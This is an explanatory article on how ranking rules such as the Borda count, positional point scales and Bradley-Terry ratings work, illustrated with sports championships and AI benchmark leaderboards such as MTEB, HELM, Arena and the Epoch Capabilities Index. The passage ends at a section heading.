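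A supporter of pairwise majority can reply that the six events were not neutral, since b beat a on four of them. But in the same events a also beat c by 4 to 2, and c beat b by 4 to 2, so the results form a cycle. The main disagreement between the two schools is whether such a cycle cancels out or is evidence about how b compares with a.

Smith also found that points systems applied in successive rounds of elimination fail the merging test, and that a competitor can lose under them by doing better on some event. Nanson's rule is one of these systems, so it has both flaws, even though it guarantees that a Condorcet winner finishes first.

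The merging test does not determine the points scale. Plurality, which gives 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest, also passes it. Young had shown in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule that passes the merging test and meets three further conditions. The rule must treat competitors alike, and when there is only one event, it must choose the winner of that event. It must also satisfy cancellation, which means that all competitors tie if, in every pair, each has beaten the other equally often.

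Cancellation forces the steps between places to be equal. If one event has the order a, b, c and another has the order c, b, a, every pair is level at 1 to 1, so cancellation requires all three to tie. Competitor a has the points for one first place and one third place, while b has the points for two second places. They can tie only if second place is worth half of first and third combined. The same idea applies to larger fields but needs more events. Plurality violates cancellation because it gives a and c one point each and b none.

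Young's 1974 theorem is about choosing winners. *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (Nitzan and Rubinstein, 1981) proves a version for full rankings. This version replaces the condition on single events with monotonicity, the requirement that doing better never lowers a competitor's rank. It also covers events with circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as happened with three programs in the 2006 poker tournament.

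How persuasive these theorems are depends on cancellation, which in effect allows a ranking to depend only on head-to-head counts. Someone who thinks that winning an event deserves extra points will reject cancellation, because a and c should then finish ahead of b in the example above. Maskin derives the Borda count differently, by weakening the independence condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem so that the order of two competitors may also depend on how many others finish between them.

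### Turning every result upside down

The Borda count also has reversal symmetry, meaning that reversing the order on every event reverses the final ranking. A competitor with n − r points on an event gets r − 1 after the reversal, so its total over m events changes from B to m(n − 1) − B, which puts the totals in the opposite order.

Reversing every ballot reverses the Borda ranking, so an evaluator who looks for the weakest model by awarding points from the bottom up will get the same list, in reverse order, as one who looks for the strongest. Plurality voting lacks this property. In Borda's example, A wins with 8 first places. If all 21 ballots are reversed, A has 13 first places, B has 7 and C has 1, so A wins again. Under plurality, the same voters would name A both the best candidate and the worst.

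### Why Bradley-Terry ratings give the same order

Many leaderboards publish ratings instead of points. A common basis is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A competitor with twice the strength of another should win two thirds of their meetings. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. It often produces the same order as counting places, though the two methods look very different.

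The reason lies in a property of the fit. At the best-fitting strengths, the number of wins that the model predicts for each competitor equals the number it actually had. If every pair met m times, then for each competitor i

wins of i = m × (sum over rivals j of πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

Adding m/2 to both sides treats i as if it had also played itself m times and won half. The sum then includes every competitor, so it is the same function of strength for all of them, and it always increases with πᵢ. Ranking by wins therefore gives the same order as ranking by strength. When every competitor takes part in every event, each pair meets once per event, and a competitor's total wins equal its Borda score.

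Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Early versions of the argument assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, but this assumption isn't needed. In the five-event example, the fitted strengths are about 4.7 for b, 3.5 for a and 1 for c. The model predicts that a will beat b 42% of the time, although a won 60% of their meetings. It fits the totals but not this pairing, so the Condorcet winner, a, comes second here as well.

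This result matters for a common method that companies use to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns a Bradley-Terry score for each answer, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to the Borda count because a model trained this way would lean towards red when most people prefer blue.

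The Bradley-Terry order and the Borda order can differ when some pairs meet more often than others. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a pair of models typically has tens to hundreds of votes on Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Suppose X wins 80 of 100 meetings with a weak model, Y wins 20 of 100 with a strong one, and Y wins 20 of its 30 meetings with X. X has won 90 of its 130 meetings and Y only 40 of its 130, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives Y twice the strength of X because it accounts for the opponents each faced. The Bradley-Terry rating is clearly the better guide when schedules are this uneven.

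Equal numbers aren't necessary. Halpern and colleagues prove a version in which an evaluator draws both members of each pair independently from the same pool, and some competitors may be drawn more often than others. The ratings then follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating a frequently drawn opponent counts for more.

The fit can also fail to exist. If a competitor has never lost, raising its rating always improves the fit, so the rating grows without limit. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives Ford's 1957 condition for preventing this: however the field is divided into two groups, somebody in each group must have beaten somebody in the other. If the two events that b won had gone b, a, c instead of b, c, a, c would never have beaten anyone and no finite fit would exist. The Borda scores would still be defined, with 8 for a, 7 for b and 0 for c. A common remedy is to add a small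 penalty for extreme ratings. With equal numbers of meetings and the same penalty for everyone, this keeps the Borda order, because the penalty also rises steadily with the rating.

Other ways of estimating the same strengths may not preserve the Borda order. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) constructs a field in which one competitor has a lower Borda score than another but always gets the higher rating. Another method uses a random walk that moves from each competitor to its rivals in proportion to how often they beat it, and rates competitors by how much time the walk spends on them. This recovers the right strengths when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true, but it can otherwise disagree with the Borda count. Suppose that 20 events produce the order a, b, c twelve times, b, c, a five times and c, b, a three times. The Borda count puts b ahead of a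 by 25 to 24, and maximum likelihood also puts b ahead, but the random walk spends slightly more time on a.

Some models replace the Bradley-Terry formula with another curve that turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If the curve has flat stretches, two competitors with different ratings can have the same predicted win rate. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses such a curve and recommends ranking competitors by predicted Borda scores instead of ratings.

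A larger departure from the Borda count occurs when competitors can't each have their own rating. A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates each score from features of the text, and changing one score changes many others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model, if its scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. The Borda count can't do this, because an answer that everyone places higher gets more points on every ballot.

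Developers sometimes simplify the data before the fit by recording only which answer the majority preferred in each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks competitors by the number of rivals they beat by pairwise majority. In the five-event example, a beats two rivals, b beats one and c beats none, so first place goes back to a.

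## How many points should each place be worth?

The Borda count makes every step between places equal, but many sports don't. A Formula One driver gets 25 points for winning a race, 18 for second place and 15 for third, so moving up from second to first gains more than twice as much as moving up from third to second. Any list of points in which a lower place never earns more than a higher one defines a positional scoring rule. Mathematicians call the list a points vector:

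(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ and s₁ > sₙ

A competitor's total is the sum of the points for its places, and the highest total wins.

Many point scales that look different produce identical rankings. If an organiser multiplies every value by a positive number a and then adds b, a competitor who had T points over m events now has aT + bm. The same formula applies to every competitor, so the order doesn't change. The scales 4, 3, 2, 1; 8, 6, 4, 2; and 5, 4, 3, 2 are the same rule, because only the relative sizes of the steps between places matter.

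The added b cancels out only if everybody has the same number of results. Szczecinski (2026) notes this for sports leagues in *Ranking by points and ordinal models*. Kondratev and colleagues mention a championship in which it could have mattered, the 2018 Toyota Racing Series, where even the fourteenth and last place earned 24 points. Robert Shwartzman won the title with 916 points to Richard Verschoor's 911, and Verschoor had failed to finish one race. If that was the only race either of them failed to finish, taking 24 points off every place would have lowered Shwartzman's total by 24 more than Verschoor's, and Verschoor would have won by 19.

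### What is second place worth?

With three competitors, rescaling and shifting can always set first place to 1 and last place to 0. That leaves one number to choose, the value s of second place. In the six-event example, the totals are:

- A: two firsts and one second, or 2 + s
- B: one first and four seconds, or 1 + 4s
- C: three firsts and one second, or 3 + s

| Value of second place | A | B | C | Order |
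|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| 0.5 (Borda count) | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | C, B, A |
| 1 (antiplurality) | 3 | 5 | 4 | B, C, A |

B passes A at s = 1/3 and passes C at s = 2/3. The Borda count uses s = 1/2, halfway between these values, so a small change in s wouldn't alter its ranking. A can't win at any value of s, because C has one more first place and the same number of second places. A's lead in the sum of scores came from the size of its margin on event 3, and points for finishing places don't reflect margins.

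Suppose first place is worth 1 point, second place s points and last place 0. In Borda's election with 21 voters, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 + 7s and C gets 6 + 14s. All three tie at s = 1/7. The order is A, B, C below that value and C, B, A above it. Plurality, which sets s = 0, therefore gives an unusual answer in this election, since any s above 1/7 reverses it.

A steep scale, with s close to 0, favours competitors that sometimes beat everybody, however badly they do the rest of the time. Plurality counts only wins. A medal table ranks by wins too, but breaks ties by second places and then third places. Such scales make sense when only the winner gets anything. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever AI model performs best on some metric, even if the runner-up is almost as good.

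A flat scale, with s close to 1, favours competitors that avoid bad finishes. Antiplurality, also called veto, gives a point for every place except the last, so the competitor with the fewest last places wins. B wins the six-event example under this rule, with one last place to C's two and A's three. Kondratev and colleagues suggest that a youth racing league might prefer a flat scale because it wants drivers to learn to complete races before they focus on speed.

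Both extremes ignore most of the order of finish, which makes their rankings less repeatable. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, tested this on reviews of proposals for time on ALMA, a large radio telescope. Each reviewer had ranked ten proposals. The researchers split the reviewers at random into two groups, produced a ranking from each group's reviews, and counted the pairs of proposals that the two rankings ordered differently. Plurality and antiplurality gave less consistent results than the Borda count, which did about as well as a scale fitted to the data. The measure counts a tie as half a disagreement, which hurts plurality in particular because plurality leaves many proposals tied on zero points.

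### Two conditions that leave one number to choose

With 20 competitors, there are 18 numbers to choose instead of one. Kondratev and colleagues, who start from a doping disqualification in biathlon, use two conditions to reduce the choice to a single number. The first is that a *unanimous winner*, a competitor that comes first in every event, must come first overall, and removing it must not change the order of the others. The second is that a *unanimous loser*, which comes last in every event, must come last overall, and removing it must not change the order of the others either.

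The Formula One scale fails the condition on winners, because removing a competitor who won every race can change the order of the others. Suppose X wins two races. Y comes second and sixth, for 18 + 8 = 26 points, and Z comes third and fourth, for 15 + 12 = 27, so Z is ahead of Y. If officials then disqualify X and everybody else moves up a place, Y has 25 + 10 = 35 points and Z has 18 + 15 = 33, so Y is ahead. Removing X increases Y's lead over Z in the first race from 3 points to 7. Removing a competitor who finished last in every race doesn't change the order, because everybody else keeps the same places and points.

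To meet both conditions, the scale must keep its shape when first or last place is removed. If last place earns 0 points and the place above it earns 1, the next place must earn more than 1. Its score can be written as 1 + p, where p is the size of the second step relative to the first. The scale for three competitors is then 0, 1, 1 + p.

A fourth competitor adds a top place worth x. If the newcomer is a unanimous winner, the other three occupy the places worth 0, 1 and 1 + p, exactly as before. If it is a unanimous loser, they occupy the places worth 1, 1 + p and x, and these values must produce the same rankings as 0, 1 and 1 + p. The lower step is now p instead of 1, so the upper step must be p² instead of p. Therefore x = 1 + p + p². Repeating the argument gives

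0, 1, 1 + p, 1 + p + p², 1 + p + p² + p³, …

Each step is p times the step below it. In a field of n, place r is worth (pⁿ⁻ʳ − 1)/(p − 1) points when p isn't 1. When p = 1, every step is 1, which is the Borda count. Kondratev and colleagues call these the geometric scoring rules. For five competitors, with first place rescaled to 100, they look like this:

| Place | p = 1/2 | p = 1 (Borda count) | p = 2 |
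|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 93 | 75 | 47 |
| 3rd | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 4th | 53 | 25 | 7 |
| 5th | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule becomes a medal table as p grows without limit, and antiplurality with similar tie-breaks as p falls towards 0. Plain plurality doesn't qualify, because everybody behind a unanimous winner would tie on zero. With three competitors, second place is worth 1/(1 + p) of a win, so the thresholds in the six-event example are p = 2 and p = 1/2, and the order between them is C, B, A.

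The Borda count, where p = 1, is the only geometric rule with reversal symmetry, meaning that reversing every result reverses the overall ranking. Scoring the reversed results with p gives the reverse of the ranking that 1/p gives on the original results, and 1 is the only positive number that equals its own reciprocal. A competitor that came last in more than half the events can still win overall with any p above 1, but not with p at or below 1. In Borda's election, A wins this way only if p is above 6.

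These conditions are easy to accept because they require so little. Few events have a competitor that always comes first or last, and if any other competitor drops out, the order of the rest can still change. The conditions also don't determine p, which depends on what the organiser wants to reward.

### A champion who never won a race

In 1999 Emilio Alzamora won the 125cc motorcycling world championship without winning any of its 16 races. He came second five times and third five times, and failed to score only once. Marco Melandri and Masao Azuma won five races each. Melandri scored nothing in four races, including the first three, and finished one point behind Alzamora, 226 to 227, a gap equal to the point Alzamora had earned for a fifteenth place.

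The table shows how much the title depended on the points by scoring the same results with the scales that Formula One has used since 1991. A competitor who wins more than the share of races in the last column is sure of the title. That share equals 1/(2 − s), where s is the value of second place when first is worth 1 and last is worth 0.

| Scale | Alzamora | Melandri | Azuma | Wins that guarantee the title |
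|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycling 1999: 25, 20, 16, 13, 11, 10, 9, … 1 | 227 | 226 | 190 | 83% |
| Formula One 1991–2002: 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 58 | 73 | 57 | 71% |
| Formula One 2003–2009: 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 86 | 86 | 67 | 83% |
| Formula One from 2010: 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 205 | 213 | 170 | 78% |
| Medal table | 0 wins | 5 wins, 2 seconds | 5 wins, 0 seconds | 50% |

Melandri would have won under two of the three Formula One scales and tied under the third. The riders might have raced differently under another scale, and organizers often choose a scale to change how people race.

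In 2008 Bernie Ecclestone, then the head of Formula One, proposed a medal system in which the driver with the most wins would be champion, with second places breaking ties. He argued that a driver lying second had no reason to risk a crash for two more points, but would attack if only a gold medal counted. A medal table is the only geometric rule that guarantees that the champion has won at least once. Under any other geometric rule, a competitor who always comes second can beat rivals who take turns winning, if the field is large enough.

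Medals can, however, decide a championship early. A driver who wins every race until just past the middle of the season has already won the title. The FIA, motor racing's governing body, recalculated past seasons and found that medals would have decided 14 championships earlier and 8 later. Formula One kept points, but in 2010 it cut the points for second place from 80% of those for a win to 72%. Kondratev and colleagues report simulations in which no other scale they tested beat the current one at both keeping the title open and preventing a driver from becoming champion without winning a race.

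Berker and colleagues also tested Formula One's scales for consistency, using the seasons from 1991 to 2018. They split each season's races at random into two groups and compared the driver rankings from each group. The changes of scale in 2003 and 2010 each made the two rankings agree more closely. The recent scales were more consistent than the Borda count, and a scale fitted to the data was slightly better still. Part of the first improvement may come from having fewer ties, since the scale used until 2002 gave no points below sixth place.

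A scale can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. But the result counts against the idea that equal steps always make the best use of the order of finish. Equal steps did so for the telescope proposals, where a fitted scale had no clear advantage, but not for racing drivers.

Football leagues face a similar choice over the value of a draw. They give 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, so a match with a winner distributes 3 points and a drawn match only 2. Szczecinski proves that the points total can contain all the information in the results about a team's strength only if every match distributes the same number of points, which makes a draw worth half a win. Across nine leagues in football, ice hockey and volleyball, scales with equal steps matched the teams' estimated strengths better than the leagues' own scales, except where the two were identical. This supports equal steps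 if the table is meant to measure strength, but a league may still want the extra point for a win to encourage teams to take risks.

### Points as estimates of margins

An organiser who has the measured results can use them to set the points. Suppose that each event's results come from the same symmetric probability distribution, independently of the other events, where symmetric means that every competitor has the same chances before the start. Then the best points for a place are the expected result of whoever finishes there, because the competitor with the most points is then the one with the highest expected total result, given only the places. Kondratev and colleagues take this theorem from Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) and Boutilier and colleagues (2015).

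If we know only that a runner came third, our best guess at their result is the average result of third-placed runners. The runner's name doesn't improve the guess, because all the runners had the same chances, and neither do results from other races, because the races are independent. Adding up these guesses across races gives the best estimate of the runner's total.

The shape of the scale depends on how results are distributed. If three results are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best averages 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the worst 1/4, so the steps are equal, as in the Borda count. If a few results tend to be exceptionally good, the scale should be steeper near the top. Under an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the expected gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third.

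Borda and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace disagreed about how to space the points because they assumed different distributions for the voters' unknown levels of support. Borda argued that if a ballot contains no margins, the steps should be equal. Laplace argued that if a voter's support for one candidate is x, support for the next could be anything less than x, so the best guess is x/2. For three candidates, that gives points of 4, 2 and 1, a geometric rule with p = 2. Equal steps follow from drawing all the values at once and sorting them, while halving follows from drawing each value somewhere below the last.

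Kondratev and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the men's 100 metres in the 2015 Diamond League, a series of athletics meetings. They measure each result as the time behind the world record of 9.58 seconds, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The winners at the six meetings scored −0.16, −0.30, −0.17, −0.54, −0.23 and −0.29, so first place is worth the average, −0.28. The same calculation for the other places gives the second column below, and rescaling it to run from 100 to 0 gives the third.

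| Place | Average result (seconds) | Points at λ = 1 | Points at λ = 100 | Borda count, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.28 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | −0.38 | 73 | 51 | 86 |
| 3rd | −0.43 | 59 | 34 | 71 |
| 4th | −0.46 | 49 | 26 | 57 |
| 5th | −0.49 | 42 | 20 | 43 |
| 6th | −0.54 | 27 | 11 | 29 |
| 7th | −0.60 | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| 8th | −0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parameter λ (lambda) describes the organiser's attitude to risk. At λ = 1 the organiser cares only about average results. At other values, the organiser first converts each result x to λˣ, or to −λˣ if λ is below 1, and then averages the converted results for each place. For first place at λ = 100, the average of 100⁻⁰·¹⁶, 100⁻⁰·³⁰ and the other four values is 0.31. Kondratev and colleagues don't choose this formula arbitrarily. It is the only continuous one that meets four conditions:

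- Adding the same amount to every result doesn't change which competitor is better.
- Doing better in every event makes a competitor better overall.
- Events in which two competitors have equal results don't affect how they compare.
- The order of the events doesn't matter.

A λ of 100 makes a run that is one second faster worth 100 times as much. But a second is a huge margin in a sprint, and a run that is a tenth of a second faster is worth only about 1.6 times as much. Suppose a steady runner scores −0.4 twice and an erratic runner scores −0.2 and −0.6. They are level at λ = 1. The erratic runner is ahead by 0.46 to 0.32 at λ = 100, and the steady runner is ahead when λ is below 1.

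Six races are too few to fix a scale. They suggest that the step from first to second should be nearly twice the step from second to third. But over 37 races from 2015 to 2019, the average results for the first seven places were −0.36, −0.41, −0.45, −0.49, −0.54, −0.58 and −0.62, which are almost equally spaced. The Diamond League's actual points, which run from 8 down to 1, were therefore close to the best scale for an organiser who cares about average times. (Eighth place averaged −0.74. Kondratev and colleagues left it out of the larger calculation because runners who have fallen behind tend to ease off.)

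Other sports also use scales close to the calculated ones. Biathlon's points are near λ = 1, while points and prize money on golf's PGA Tour are near λ = 1.4, which makes a score one stroke lower worth 1.4 times as much. This could explain why erratic golfers earn more than steadier ones with slightly better averages. The researchers chose λ to fit the points, so the match doesn't prove that golf's organisers had such a formula in mind. The geometric rules fit the sprint data well but not the golf data, where the gaps are large at both ends of the field and small in the middle.

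In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) extend the theorem to organisers who care more about high or low results than about the average. They prove that, with enough events, some points system is still at least as good as any other method based on finishing places. The best scale approaches plurality as the emphasis moves towards a competitor's single best result, and antiplurality as it moves towards the single worst.

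### Unequal benchmarks and unequal models

Kondratev and colleagues call the symmetry assumption "a strong one" even for athletes. AI tests break the theorem's assumptions because benchmarks differ from each other and some models are clearly stronger than others before testing begins.

The winner in New York in 2015 was 0.54 seconds outside the world record, slower than the man who came seventh in Doha. But a difference in difficulty doesn't by itself change the best points for each place, because if conditions slow everybody by the same amount, the gaps between places stay the same.

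A single scale of points works less well when the spread of scores varies more between events. First and last place were between 0.22 and 0.40 seconds apart at all six sprint meetings, so one scale suits them all fairly well. The spreads vary far more in the six-event example. Its average scores, where lower is better, are 2.37 for first place, 3.24 for second and 3.82 for third. If first place is worth 1 point and third place 0, these averages make second place worth 0.40. Those points give the order C, B, A, the reverse of the order by total score, because a single scale can't have larger steps on event 3 than on event 4.

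On many AI benchmarks, difficulty also affects how widely scores spread. When a test is so easy that nearly every model scores close to 100%, all the models may fall within a few points of each other, while a harder test may spread them over fifty points. First place then means a small lead on the easy test and a large lead on the harder one.

What a first place means also depends on how a test scores its tasks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two tests in which AI agents try to make software run faster. GSO scores each of its 102 tasks as a success or a failure, so each success adds 0.98 points to an agent's score out of 100. SWE-fficiency scores each task by a speed-up ratio. An agent that comes first on a GSO task has succeeded where others failed, while first place on a SWE-fficiency task can reflect a small or large gain in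 speed.

Min-max scaling, which gives every event the same spread, removes much of this problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to each benchmark before averaging. In the six-event example, this scaling makes second place worth 0.46 of a win, and the points then give the same order as the rescaled scores (C, B, A). By rescaling, the organiser has in effect decided that every benchmark matters equally, a judgement that can't be derived from the theorem.

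The models aren't interchangeable either. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) ranks 51 models on tests of skills such as spatial reasoning, treating each benchmark as a voter. Within the Qwen-VL family, the order follows model size exactly, so anyone who knew the sizes could have predicted it. The best estimate of a model's score then depends on which model it is as well as on its place. Using that estimate to set points would mean giving two models different points for the same place, which would be indefensible on any leaderboard.

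An evaluator could restore the symmetry by ignoring the models' names, since an unnamed model is as likely as any other to be the strongest. But a strong model tends to do well on every benchmark, so its place on one then gives information about its likely score on the next. Results on different benchmarks are therefore no longer independent, and the theorem still does not apply.

Armstrong and Mattei measured how much such failures matter in simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates. When some candidates were stronger than others, the best scale had roughly the shape the theorem predicts, but moved further from it as the candidates became more unequal. In another simulation, they placed voters and candidates at random in a space and had voters prefer the nearest candidates, so neighbouring voters tended to agree. The best scales were then often very different from the predicted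 ones, though in one version the Borda count did about as well as the best scale they found. Benchmarks that test overlapping skills are like neighbouring voters, so overlap between tests may be a bigger problem for calculated points than inequality between models.

Calculated points also go out of date. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) notes that they suit only the distribution used to calculate them, and this distribution shifts whenever new models arrive or a benchmark becomes too easy. The paper's alternative, binomial voting, uses a scale that depends only on the number of competitors. With three competitors, it gives the same order as the Borda count. With four, it awards 15, 11, 5 and 1 points, so the largest gap is between second and third place.

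## Which rules do AI leaderboards use, and how often would another rule change the order?

Few well-known AI leaderboards award points for finishing places. Most average scores or fit ratings instead. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes MTEB, which ranks text-embedding models, as the most notable exception. Stanford University's HELM also used finishing places at first but later dropped them.

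### Averages and win rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each model a single score called the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the index is a weighted average of scores on nine tests. The tests fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) that count for 25% each, and each test counts for between 5% and 15%.

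The index weights each test as a whole, whatever its number of tasks. CritPt, a set of 40 hard physics problems, and HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, each count for 10%. Solving one more CritPt problem therefore adds 0.25 points to a model's index, while one more correct answer on HLE-Diamond adds 0.01. As in any average, a test's effect also depends on how widely its scores are spread. A spread of two points on a test that counts for 15% can separate models by only 0.3 points, while a spread of 20 points on a test that counts for 5% can separate them by 1 point.

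Some of the weights reflect judgements about what a good model should do. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, contributes two scores. Accuracy counts for 10%, and another 5% rewards models for not guessing when they don't know the answer. Cutting the rate of such guesses by 20 percentage points therefore adds as much to the total as raising accuracy by 10 points.

One part of this otherwise cardinal index is ordinal. On AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15% of the index, Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs and turns the results into an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess. That part of a model's average therefore depends on how it fares against other models.

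HELM moved from ordinal to cardinal aggregation. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced it in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) and at first ranked models by mean win rate. Liang, Mai and colleagues write in *HELM Lite* (2023) that HELM was originally meant to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A toxicity rate can't naturally be added to a running time, and Gordienko and colleagues say HELM counted wins because its metrics were mismatched in this way.

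In 2025 a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, ranked models by mean score instead. Gordienko and colleagues report two reasons for the change. A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, and it is sensitive to small variations in scores. Suppose a leaderboard has ten tests, and all the models score within a point of each other on one of them. A model that gains one point on that test could go from last place to first, which would raise its mean win rate by 10 percentage points and its mean score by 0.1 points.

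Later HELM leaderboards kept the mean. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by their mean score on seven Arabic-language tests. In June 2026 its maintainers disclosed that a bug had removed the background text from some questions and that fixing it slightly changed some scores. Such a correction changes a mean only slightly, but a win rate may stay the same or jump, depending on how close the rival models' scores are. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

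### Fitted scales and ratings

An average is fair only if every model takes the same tests, since a model that took only the hard ones would look weak. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by estimating how hard each test is. It uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and places models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

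expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It publishes an estimate for each model with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

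This is still cardinal aggregation, but the difference in capability that a margin represents depends on the fit for each benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A 20-point lead on WeirdML is therefore evidence of the same difference in capability as a 47-point lead on ARC-AGI. The same margin also represents a larger difference near the ends of the scale. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 60% takes about 2 ECI points, and going from 89% to 99% takes about 12.

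When benchmarks disagree about two models, a steep benchmark has more influence than a shallow one that is equally noisy, because an error of the same size in its scores shifts the capability estimate less. The ECI can therefore differ from a plain average even if every model has taken every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, compares the method to item response theory, which was developed for school and university exams.

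The simplest model in that family, the Rasch model, gives every question the same slope. Stanford CRFM (2025) compared Rasch estimates with average scores on one dataset, Civil Comments, and found that both put the AI systems in the same order. The orders match when all systems answer the same questions, for the same reason that Bradley-Terry ratings follow win counts.

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, lets visitors ask whatever they like instead of using a fixed set of questions, and fits Bradley-Terry ratings to their votes. Each vote compares two models without recording a margin, so the same data can't be used to rank models by mean score. Simple win counts would also be unreliable, because some pairs of models are compared more often than others.

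Open questions have an advantage, since the test can change as people find new uses for the models. But developers can also influence which models are compared. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) observes that companies with proprietary models tend to score higher on Arena, and that companies that release more models also seem to score higher. This doesn't prove that extra releases raise a company's score, because the strongest developers may have more models to release.

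Hugging Face's *HUMAINE*, another leaderboard based on human votes, turns its ratings back into something close to a Borda count. It fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, then uses the ratings to calculate each model's expected score if it met every other model once, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 27 models, the maximum is 26.

### Places and means side by side

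MTEB, a benchmark for embedding models, publishes both a Borda rank and mean scores, so its results show how much the choice of rule affects the order. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that software can search for texts or group them by meaning. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, expanded the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and built smaller test sets from them. They treated each task as a voter and chose the Borda count because earlier work by Colombo and colleagues had found it more robust than averaging.

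On the main multilingual set, with 12 models and 132 tasks, the Borda count and the mean give the same top five. Below that, the order changes:

| Model | Borda rank | Borda score | Mean score | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 6 | 830 | 52.0 | 8 |
| multilingual-e5-small | 7 | 784 | 55.5 | 6 |
| LaBSE | 8 | 719 | 52.1 | 7 |

The first model is 3.5 points behind the second on the mean but ahead of it by about a third of a place per task. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that it was trained on a narrower range of languages and does disproportionately well on those, which probably explains why the two rules order the models differently. In a separate set of tasks in Indian languages, for example, it scored only 44.2 at matching sentences with their translations, against 73.7 for multilingual-e5-small. A gap that large lowers the model's mean a lot but can move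 it down only a few places.

The Borda ranking still depends partly on how MTEB's designers chose the tasks. Of the 132 tasks, 43 test classification and 6 test reranking, in which a model reorders search results, so classification has about seven times as many votes as reranking. MTEB also publishes a mean that gives each category equal weight.

The *Kendall correlation* measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of pairs of competitors that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. A correlation of 0 means that the rankings disagree on half of the pairs, as two random orders would on average. Twelve models form 66 pairs. On the multilingual set, the Borda count and the mean disagree on two of them, so the correlation is (64 − 2)/66, or 0.94.

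Colombo and colleagues made the same comparison on three older benchmarks. The table puts their results next to those calculated from MTEB's published figures.

| Benchmark | Competitors | Kendall correlation between mean and Borda count | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB, European languages | 12 | 0.97 | 1 of 66 |
| MTEB, multilingual | 12 | 0.94 | 2 of 66 |
| GLUE | 105 | 0.92 | about 220 of 5,460 |
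| SuperGLUE | 24 | 0.91 | about 12 of 276 |
| MTEB, Indian languages | 12 | 0.91 | 3 of 66 |
| XTREME | 15 | 0.82 | about 9 of 105 |

The leader is the same under both rules in all six cases. Other competitors can change position even when the correlation is high. On XTREME, a test of models in many languages, the system in third place by mean score came sixth by finishing places. In a field as large as GLUE's, a couple of hundred pairs can be reversed even with a correlation of 0.92.

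Colombo and colleagues also tested how much the rankings depend on the choice of tasks by repeatedly ranking the systems on a random subset of the tasks and comparing the result with the ranking on all tasks. Rankings by finishing place changed less than rankings by mean score. This supports the Borda count if the tasks are a sample from a larger set of possible tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the Borda order is right.

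The systems in these older studies are long obsolete, but comparing the rules doesn't depend on how good the systems were. Rofin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the ordinary and geometric means, except that the disagreement was further down the rankings.

### Seventy-two rules on the same mathematics tests

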